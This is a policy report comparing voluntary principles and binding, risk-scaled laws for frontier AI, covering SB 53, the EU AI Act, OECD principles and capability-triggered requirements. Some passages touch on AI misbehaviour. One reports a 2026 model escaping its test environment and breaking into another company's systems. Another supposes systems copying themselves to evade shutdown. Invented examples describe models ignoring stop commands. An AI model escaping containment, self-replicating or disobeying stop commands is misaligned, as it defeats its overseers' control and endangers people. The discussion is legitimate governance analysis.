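# Binding law and voluntary principles for frontier AI: how duties and penalties can rise with risk

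## What binding law and voluntary principles are, and what can rise with risk

Governments can steer the companies that build the most capable AI systems by publishing principles and asking companies to follow them, or by passing laws and penalising companies that break them. Many arrangements combine the two, and some place heavier demands on certain models, on the grounds that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon needs closer attention than one that can only draft emails. People who accept this reasoning still disagree about what the heavier demands should be, what should trigger them, and whether they need to be legally binding.

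### Frontier AI, training compute and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract. The exact definition is unsettled. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects competing definitions based on relative capability, on capability together with danger, and on computing power, along with the view that the term is hype. The wording from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which produced a set of voluntary safety commitments, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can stop qualifying because a rival releases a better one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, and adds that the boundary also depends on the tools and permissions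 people give a model.

A company facing fines needs to know, preferably before it starts training, whether a law applies to it, so legislators in California and the European Union have set thresholds based on training compute. This is the amount of computation used to make a model, usually expressed as a number of arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), calls a general-purpose model a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for extra duties at 10^25, which *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) adopts as one test of what counts as frontier.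 A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore over the European threshold but under the Californian one.

Compute is only a proxy for a model's danger. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

A safety framework is a developer's published account of the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a named safeguard if a model shows a named capability. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model gives novices real help with a pathogen, it will hold back release until its filters block that help. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies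 had published or announced such frameworks by November 2025, and these focused mostly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking, and on models that act autonomously. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management of this kind as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into legal requirements.

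### Hard law, soft law and the range between them

Hard law means legally binding rules that a regulator or court can enforce. Soft law means principles, codes, standards and commitments that set expectations without legal force of their own. Many legal scholars hold that a rule either binds or doesn't, and some deny that soft law is law at all because they define law as binding. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, side instead with Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international institutions who describe a range that varies in obligation, precision and delegation. Shaffer and Pollack still see merit in both views, because a judge deciding a case has to say whether a rule binds, while the people negotiating the rule can make it more or less binding in several ways. Anyone designing rules for AI is in the negotiators' position.

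*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out the definitions and treats each dimension as a matter of degree.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that a breach exposes them to legal claims and remedies. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, ranks low on obligation. Its signatories ruled out registering it with the United Nations, which signalled that they did not intend it to operate as a treaty.

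Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires or forbids. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is imprecise because it prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide, case by case, what that phrase covers.

Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer had binding, detailed rules but gave outside bodies little power to implement them.

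A national statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on obligation, delegation and precision. For mixed cases, Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, so they rank the vague Sherman Act as harder law than the detailed Montreal Protocol. They also distinguish how hard a law is from how strict it is and whether people comply with it. A non-binding declaration can have the same wording as a treaty, and a precise rule may constrain people less than a vague one. For example, drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour, and who take "drive slowly" to mean ten below their usual speed, will go slower under that instruction than under a limit of 55.

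A document's label doesn't reliably show how binding it is. American executive orders on AI, for example, have been classed as both hard and soft law. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) counts President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as hard law because it required developers of large models to report their training compute. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for federal assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and it forbids mandatory licensing. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls this order a textbook example of soft law.

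SB 53 is harder to classify. The act requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a safety framework and then comply with it. Obligation is therefore high, and so is delegation, because the state's Attorney General can sue and a court can impose a penalty. But the act lets the developer decide much of the framework's content, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. Breaking a published commitment is against the law, so a developer that commits to less takes on fewer legal duties.

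Binding rules are in the minority in the jurisdictions researchers have counted. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, and found that 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so the figure describes rule-making in places that mostly use AI developed elsewhere. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that people who hear the term "AI regulation" may assume they have enforceable protection and trust products more than they should.

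### Duties, supervision and sanctions

"Heavier rules for riskier models" can mean at least three things, and European law on chemical plants clearly shows two of them. One is that duties rise with the hazard. The law sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Operators in both tiers must take steps to prevent major accidents, but only upper-tier operators must also prepare a safety report and an internal emergency plan (IEEP, *Major accident hazards*, 2022).

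Supervision can also rise with risk. Under *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), inspectors must visit an upper-tier site at least once a year and a lower-tier site at least once every three years, unless the authority has drawn up an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. More frequent visits let inspectors notice sooner if an operator stops meeting its duties, but they don't add to those duties.

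The third thing is the sanction, the legal consequence of a breach, such as a fine, a corrective order, a suspension or a criminal charge. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A legislature can raise any one of the three without raising the others. For example, it could require far more paperwork from the makers of dangerous models but keep the same small fine for everyone who fails to file it.

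### Two meanings of severity

When people say penalties should match "severity", they can mean the severity of the possible harm or of the violation. Bengio and colleagues use the first sense when they define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In that sense, a model that could assist a biological attack is a more severe matter than one that could leak a mailing list. The severity of a violation depends on how late the report was, how false the statement was, and whether the company acted deliberately.

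SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. But it sets the civil penalty, up to one million dollars per violation, by "the severity of the violation". The act does not specify whether a late report is a more severe violation when the model is more dangerous. Under Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, authorities must weigh the gravity of the infringement "and of its consequences", including the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, refers to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement but omits the phrase about consequences, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

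Duties and penalties also apply at different times. Some duties apply before anything goes wrong, because a model or its developer belongs to a tier, meaning a class with its own set of duties. California's act, for example, requires a frontier developer whose group took in more than 500 million dollars in the previous year to publish a framework. Other duties apply only after an event. The same act gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties follow a breach and may depend on what the company did, the harm that resulted, or both.

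### One late report, two models

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Alder makes a modest model that plans delivery routes and runs warehouse equipment. Birch makes a much stronger model that runs the same equipment and, in tests, has given expert-level help with dangerous pathogens. In the same week, each model fails to act on a stop command, a machine keeps moving, and a worker breaks an arm. Both companies must tell the regulator within 15 days, but each reports on day 40 and blames confusion between two of its departments.

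Under a law that bases fines only on the violation, Alder and Birch would pay the same amount, since each reported 25 days late for the same reason. Under a law that scales duties with risk, Alder may owe nothing, because it had no deadline to miss if only high-tier developers have to report. If the law scales supervision instead, the fines are equal but Alder is more likely to escape one. If neither company had reported, a yearly inspection could have exposed Birch within twelve months, while Alder, on a three-year cycle, might have gone undetected for most of those three years.

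If the fine instead depends on the harm that could have happened, Birch pays more than Alder for identical conduct. The higher fine can be defended on the grounds that Birch's silence was in a way worse, even though some would object that Birch did nothing worse than Alder. For 25 days the authorities did not know that a model with the abilities of Birch's had stopped obeying commands, which was more dangerous than not knowing the same about Alder's model. If that is right, the two meanings of severity are distinct but not independent, because the danger of the model is part of what makes the silence serious.

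A fine based on actual harm again treats the two companies alike, because each accident broke one person's arm. If Alder's worker had died, Alder would pay more, even though its model is the weaker of the two. A law that responds to conduct would also punish Alder more severely if the muddle there had really been a decision to hide the accident, or if this were its third late report that year.

Under California's SB 53, the duty to report depends on the size of the model, and the civil penalty depends on the developer's revenue. Suppose that Birch's model is above 10^26 operations and Alder's is below. Alder does not have to report, though the act encourages it to. Birch must report within 15 days. If its group's revenue exceeds 500 million dollars, Birch faces a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for failing to report. If the revenue is lower, Birch must still report, but the act's civil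 penalty does not apply, however dangerous the model is.

### Where the positions divide

Supporters of voluntary principles hold that shared expectations can guide developers without the rigidity of statute. The OECD AI Principles are one example, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists them as soft law with 47 adherents. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, in work separate from the safety report he chairs, want binding requirements that take effect when a model reaches given capabilities. Others would combine the two approaches, and many of them draw on responsive regulation, a theory of enforcement that begins with persuasion and brings in heavier sanctions depending on how a company behaves.

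Much of the disagreement is about factual questions, such as whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce and whether anyone can measure a model's risk well enough to put it in the right tier. People also disagree about how large a penalty must be to change a developer's behavior, and whether regulators can enforce binding rules at a justifiable cost before harm occurs.

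## The case for voluntary principles

People who favour voluntary rules for AI can point to the OECD's AI Principles, which governments have maintained since 2019. The OECD, a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries that publishes policy standards, adopted them in May of that year as part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It revised the Recommendation in 2023 and 2024.

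### What the OECD principles ask for

The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The five recommendations that follow are for governments to invest in AI research, build up the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, keep their rules flexible and compatible with those of other countries, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

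The accountability principle bears most directly on dangerous models. Under it, organisations that build or run AI systems should answer for the systems' proper functioning. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later work out why a system produced a given output, and manage risk systematically from a system's design to its retirement. The 2024 revision moved traceability and risk management under this heading. It also expanded the safety principle, under which people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

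The principles set no thresholds, and most of their expectations depend on an organisation's role, the context and the state of the art. Alder, whose warehouse model is modest, and Birch, whose model is much more dangerous, should both manage their risks. Under a fair reading, Birch should do more than Alder, but Birch decides how much more. On the range that Abbott and colleagues describe, the principles are near the soft end in obligation, precision and delegation.

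Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to its AI principles. Forty-two countries signed up at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). White & Case's *AI Watch* counts 46 governments by July 2021, and the more recent figure, cited in the previous section, is 47.

An adherent that does nothing faces no legal consequence. The OECD describes its Recommendations as political commitments that are "not legally binding", though adherents are expected to do their best to implement them. The text doesn't assign a court or agency to hear complaints. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee must report to the organisation's Council on implementation within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. A government that has ignored the principles since May 2024 may therefore receive no formal feedback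 until 2029, and even then the committee has no duty to name it. The committee's 2024 report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, but the committee had itself proposed the text it was assessing.

### How the principles spread

Legislators have borrowed from the OECD's voluntary principles. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, which now covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use very similar wording. A product is therefore likely to count as AI under both laws or neither, even though the laws set different compute thresholds. Supporters can fairly claim this as an achievement of soft law, but it is weaker evidence that soft law makes companies more careful, because a definition doesn't prescribe any conduct.

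In October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code builds on the OECD principles but is more specific. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before release, watching for misuse and incidents afterwards, and publishing reports on what a model can and can't do.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer the same questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The answers are self-reported, and a company can stop reporting without penalty. But the shared questions let outsiders compare developers and notice where an answer lacks detail.

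### Executive Order 14409

The American scheme of 2026 deals with frontier models more directly. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its third section gave the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things.

The agencies had to develop a classified set of tests for a model's advanced cyber capabilities and choose the score or standard at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies.

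The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and it can help choose those partners. The order sets confidentiality, security and intellectual property conditions on this access. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models.

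The threshold here is based on capability, whereas California and the EU use training compute. In principle this tracks the danger more closely, since it would cover only models that are very good at hacking, whatever their size. The drawback is secrecy. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

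Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May. The draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* has the same clause against licensing and almost the same wording, but would have given the government up to 90 days. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly raised the industry's worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead.

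The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders know its contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does. A month later, a source in another Axios *Scoop* (2026) described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

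The White House added a second voluntary document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. Its main commitments are independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Why supporters prefer rules that do not bind

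Much of the argument for soft law rests on the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law can, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long written about. *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), by Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer, built on the idea. Thierer, an American policy analyst, applied it to AI in a 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog on technology policy. He argues that by the time legislators understand one technology, the next has arrived. By then, Congress had spent several sessions on driverless-car bills that both parties broadly supported, and at least a dozen years on privacy law, without passing either. On this argument, even someone who wants strict regulation should have a backup plan.

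That last point is hard to answer because it requires only that soft law be adopted sooner than hard law, even if it is no better. But it applies mostly to Congress. The EU and California have both passed laws on frontier models since Thierer wrote.

Voluntary rules are also easy to revise. The OECD's Council adopted the new definition of an AI system 23 days after the Digital Policy Committee approved it. The review window in the American order shrank from 90 days to 30 in under two weeks. Changing a statute usually takes another vote, unless legislators have given an agency the power to adjust the details. But a government can also easily drop a voluntary rule, and a company that has spent money to comply can't be sure its rivals will have to do the same next year.

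Thierer worries more about the harm a mistaken rule can do. If companies must ask permission before they offer a product, some useful products never appear, and nobody can count them. Thierer would rather treat innovators as innocent until proven guilty and use existing law to deal with harms when they occur. The 90-day review window might have been such a mistake. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed to a recent three-month span in which companies released six models. If the developers had submitted all six for 90 days each, reviewers would have faced a backlog and customers a long wait. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the final order, welcomes the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Developers can decline a window that long if the scheme is voluntary, but a statutory window would bind them all until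 the legislature amended it.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, agree that regulating AI well will be unusually difficult. Yet some of their examples are reasons not to wait. The International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 percent a year. Thierer's approach depends on early harms being small enough to learn from. If the first serious failure of a frontier model could kill thousands of people, a rule that comes too late may lead to far more harm than a badly written one. The weight of the argument from mistaken rules therefore depends on how likely and how imminent one thinks such a failure is.

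Soft law also crosses borders more easily than statute. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. A binding treaty would hardly have moved that fast, but governments could agree quickly partly because the principles required so little of them. The American framework doesn't reach as far, since it depends on companies wanting to stay in Washington's "good graces". A source used that phrase in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) and added that China doesn't care about that.

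Another advantage is that people who understand the technology can help write the rules. The OECD drew on more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Its Council adopted the resulting principles three months later. However, the advantage depends on who is invited. The White House showed its 2026 framework to industry in closed meetings, and companies without an invitation did not learn what was in it. Smaller and open-source developers fear that a few dominant firms are shaping American policy and that the framework will entrench closed, "government-approved" models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). An open legislative hearing might have served these developers better.

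The argument from candour is that companies will reveal more if disclosure can't lead to penalties. A developer that hands over an unreleased model reveals trade secrets and perhaps serious flaws. If officials can fine the company for what they find, its lawyers have reason to limit what it discloses. Under voluntary agreements, developers have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). These agreements show that companies will open their models to officials who can't punish them, but not that they would reveal less under a legal duty, because federal law imposed no such duty to compare them with.

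This candour extends only to officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not let the public see the results and did not include every frontier developer. It also warns of gaps in the new framework if major companies stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. A developer that declines to take part may have the model that most needs testing.

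### Consequences without a regulator

Critics often object that nothing happens to a company that ignores a voluntary rule. Supporters reply that customers, courts and the public impose penalties. Thierer also stresses that binding law still applies alongside voluntary rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive practices, regulators of cars, medical devices and consumer goods can recall products, and injured people can sue.

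Reputation is the most immediate of these pressures. A survey by Arizona State University researchers, which Thierer cites, found 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2016 to 2019, with governments behind 36 percent of them. The researchers argued that a public commitment creates expectations about what an organisation will do next. Customers, employees and journalists can then hold it to its word. Once most of its rivals have signed up, a company that stays out also becomes conspicuous, and Ropes & Gray warns that companies which sit out the American framework may face informal pressure. Reputational pressure works only if outsiders can find out what a company promised and whether it kept its promise. The OECD's published reports help them do that.

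Procurement can give a voluntary standard more force, because a buyer can write it into a contract. The standard then binds the seller, who can lose the sale or face a claim for breach if it falls short. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, and argues that such standards can shape expectations across a market. A public buyer could also ask more of suppliers with more dangerous models, which would make the consequences rise with risk. However, the buyer has leverage only over companies that want its business.

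Negligence law can turn a common practice into something close to a duty. Suppose the worker who broke an arm when Birch's model ignored a stop command sues the company. The worker would have to show that Birch failed to take reasonable care. A lawyer could point out that the OECD principles call for a way to override a misbehaving system, and that Birch's competitors test their overrides before every release. The court would not have to accept the principles as the legal standard, but the more companies follow a practice, the harder it is for Birch to argue that following it would have been unreasonable. Ropes & Gray expects the same of the American order, because voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become "de facto standards of care". The usual example is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide from the American standards institute.

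An insurer might charge more for liability cover, or refuse it, if a developer does not follow a standard such as the G7 code. This is the most speculative of the indirect sanctions, because insurers normally price a risk from records of past losses, and there is little such record for the worst harms that frontier models might cause.

Indirect sanctions are therefore real, but they are rather poorly suited to severe risk. Damages for negligence depend on actual harm, so a company with a dangerous model pays nothing if the model happens not to have caused any. Damages also come only after the injury, and those from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. The recall powers that Thierer lists belong to agencies that oversee particular products, and a general-purpose model used over the internet doesn't clearly fall under any of them. The FTC and future claimants can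 also hold a company to a detailed public promise, so cautious lawyers may advise it to promise less.

### Whether the American order is voluntary only in name

Some critics of the American scheme make nearly the opposite complaint, that the consequences of refusing to cooperate have become too serious for the scheme to count as voluntary. Their main evidence is from June 2026.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline (Newsday, 2026). The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of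 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Two weeks later, the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026).

That same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. The government cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does.

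This misdescribes the order's legal effect. The text rules out licensing, and a developer that refuses to hand over a model would not violate the order. A separate Just Security article argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme through this order anyway, because doing so would require statutory authority that the order does not invoke.

The claim about practice is stronger, though the Anthropic case supports it less well than critics suggest. The Center for American Progress describes the administration as punishing companies that don't comply with its requests. But Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government, according to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). If that is right, the directive was not punishment for refusing to be tested, and Anthropic's cooperation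 did not protect it.

OpenAI's decision is better evidence of pressure. Two weeks after a competitor's models went offline, the company gave up a planned launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its product cannot easily refuse a voluntary review.

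Defenders of soft law can reasonably reply that the compulsion came from a binding statute, which Congress passed eight years before the order and which gives officials wide discretion. Without the order, officials could have used the same power with no agreed process. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of this in May, when the order seemed to have been abandoned. They expected the government to get access to models anyway, through back channels and on terms that officials would set case by case.

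But a voluntary process can only prevent that if its terms are settled and companies can rely on them. The White House has kept the framework private, so outsiders cannot check whether officials are asking for more than it allows. The June directive also weakens the argument that a voluntary process encourages candour. A company that thinks a flaw in its model could lead to an export ban has much the same reason to hide it as a company that expects a fine.

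## The case for binding requirements triggered by capability

If developers have reason to hide flaws even under a voluntary scheme, a government could require them to show that a model is safe instead of relying on what they choose to reveal. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI. Their 23 co-authors include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

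### From competition to the burden of proof

The argument starts with competition between companies to build systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. In 2024, investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. Safety research takes time and money, so a company that waits for it may fall behind rivals willing to take more risk. Each company then has a reason to do less safety work, even if all would prefer to go slower.

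Some of the resulting harm may be irreversible. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which may differ from the behaviour they want, so a capable system could pursue goals that nobody chose. If it could also exploit security holes and copy itself across servers, as computer worms do, people might be unable to stop it. Thierer's advice to deal with harms as they occur works only if society survives the early ones and learns from them. Bengio and colleagues doubt that it will, so they think preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

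Testing can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. A model that fails at a task in a test may succeed when someone words the request differently, trains it a little more or gives it better tools. The authors therefore reject the presumption that a powerful model is safe until someone proves otherwise. They also doubt that governments can quickly acquire the expertise to test models reliably, whereas developers already know their own systems well. They conclude that developers should carry the burden of proof.

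The claim about irreversible harm is the most contestable part, and the authors acknowledge that researchers disagree about how extreme risks would arise. Some evidence has appeared since. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Nichols (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Developers can evidently lose control of a model temporarily, which makes a permanent loss of control easier to imagine, though the incident was far from that.

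### Requirements that take effect automatically

A legislature that regulates very powerful systems now may burden companies over a danger that never arrives, but if it waits until the danger is obvious, passing a statute may take years. To avoid both problems, Bengio and colleagues propose policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Legislators would vote once, in advance, and the strict requirements would apply only if a model reached a milestone.

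Tying requirements to capability could also make agreement easier. People who expect dramatic progress within three years can support the law because it will be ready in time, while people who expect the technology to stall soon can support it because they think its stricter parts will probably never apply.

The authors add that requirements should relax if progress slows, but they don't explain how. Slower progress can't by itself justify lifting a duty, because a model that has reached a milestone still has that ability. They probably mean that the heavier requirements would take effect later, or never. A legislature could also lift a requirement once defences are strong enough to handle the danger, which would fit the authors' view that the heaviest controls should last only "until adequate protections are ready".

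Requirements that take effect automatically also depend on somebody deciding whether a model has reached the milestone. If the developer decides, it has a commercial reason to look less hard for signs that it has.

### From incident reports to a halt

Bengio and colleagues propose measures that range from light to heavy, although they don't number the levels or assign a milestone to each.

The lightest measures give the government information. Regulators would protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, keep a register of frontier systems and their data, and monitor the use of supercomputers. Developers would also have to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. The auditors would inspect the model's internals and fine-tune it (train it further) to find out what someone determined to misuse it could get from it.

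The safety case comes above these. It is a structured, evidence-backed argument by the developer that a system's risk is within an accepted limit. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write them. The developer identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and makes claims specific enough for evidence to prove them wrong. The government sets the limit and has experts check the argument. One attraction is that the same duty takes more work to meet as the danger rises. A company can show fairly easily that a weak model couldn't do much harm, but for a strong one it has to show that its safeguards will hold.

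Developers would also be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harms that foreseeably result from releasing a system whose behaviour they can't predict. Birch, the invented company with the more dangerous model, therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody knew what the model would do.

The strictest measures are for exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could escape human control. Governments should be ready to license their development, limit their autonomy in important social roles, restrict who can use them, and require security that would keep out a foreign state's hackers. They should also be able to halt development and deployment when a worrying capability appears. The proposal is also meant to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

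The proposal mainly increases duties and supervision as risk rises. It calls for "enforceable consequences" but doesn't include a schedule of fines. Even an order to halt isn't really a penalty, because it depends on what a model can do, and a company might have to stop without having broken any rule.

### A biological milestone, step by step

One possible milestone is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. This is one of the "red lines" in a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the framework also has "yellow lines", which give early warning.

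Suppose a legislature writes both lines into law and a regulator designs a test for them. The regulator recruits volunteers with no training in biology, gives half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and asks everyone to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. The model has crossed the yellow line if the group using it succeeds one and a half times as often as the other group, and the red line if it succeeds three times as often.

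Birch registers its new model before training begins. Halfway through, auditors fine-tune a copy so that it stops refusing requests, and they measure a ratio of 1.6. This crosses the yellow line, so Birch must begin a safety case and tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could remove any safeguard.

The finished model scores 3.4, so Birch needs an accepted safety case and a licence before it can release the model. Birch claims that its filters stop all but one in 10,000 dangerous requests, but outside testers get through once in 200 attempts. The safety case therefore fails and the regulator refuses a public release, though it lets a few vetted laboratories use the model under supervision. If the auditors had also found that the weights were easy to steal, the regulator could have ordered Birch to stop training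 a stronger successor. Six months later Birch has better filters, the testers confirm the one-in-10,000 figure, and the regulator grants the licence.

Alder's routing model, by contrast, helps the volunteers no more than the search engine does. Alder reports that result and owes nothing further.

Birch loses six months of sales without having done anything wrong. If it had hidden the auditors' first result, that would have been a violation, and the law would need a penalty for it. Companies can expect to lose money merely by reaching a milestone, so a capability-based law has to make hiding a result more expensive than disclosing it.

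### If-then commitments as a bridge

Since legislation takes time, Bengio and colleagues ask the major companies to make detailed if-then commitments in the meantime, which independent experts should scrutinise. Regulators could then use the best commitments when they write standards for every company, which would give developers some reason to compete over who promises most.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea with the evaluation group METR in 2023, gives the usual formula in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the company delays deployment until they are. The paper presents this as a way to prepare for dangers that current models don't yet pose without needlessly slowing the technology. This works like the automatic milestone, except that a company makes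 the rule and can change it.

Karnofsky thought companies' safety promises could be useful even if they could be broken. Looking back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes them as a "forcing function" because a company that has said a model is unsafe without certain safeguards will work hard to have them ready, if only because falling short would be embarrassing.

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the commitments it had set itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports two of the company's reasons. One is that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The other is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

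The first of these reasons supports Bengio and colleagues, because a law that binds every developer removes much of the disadvantage of stopping, at least within one country. The second applies to binding law as well. A developer would lose just as much by reaching a statutory milestone and, if it controlled the tests, would have the same motive to find nothing. The auditors therefore need access from the start of development, since otherwise the company decides whether the rest of the law applies to it.

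### What Bengio has proposed since

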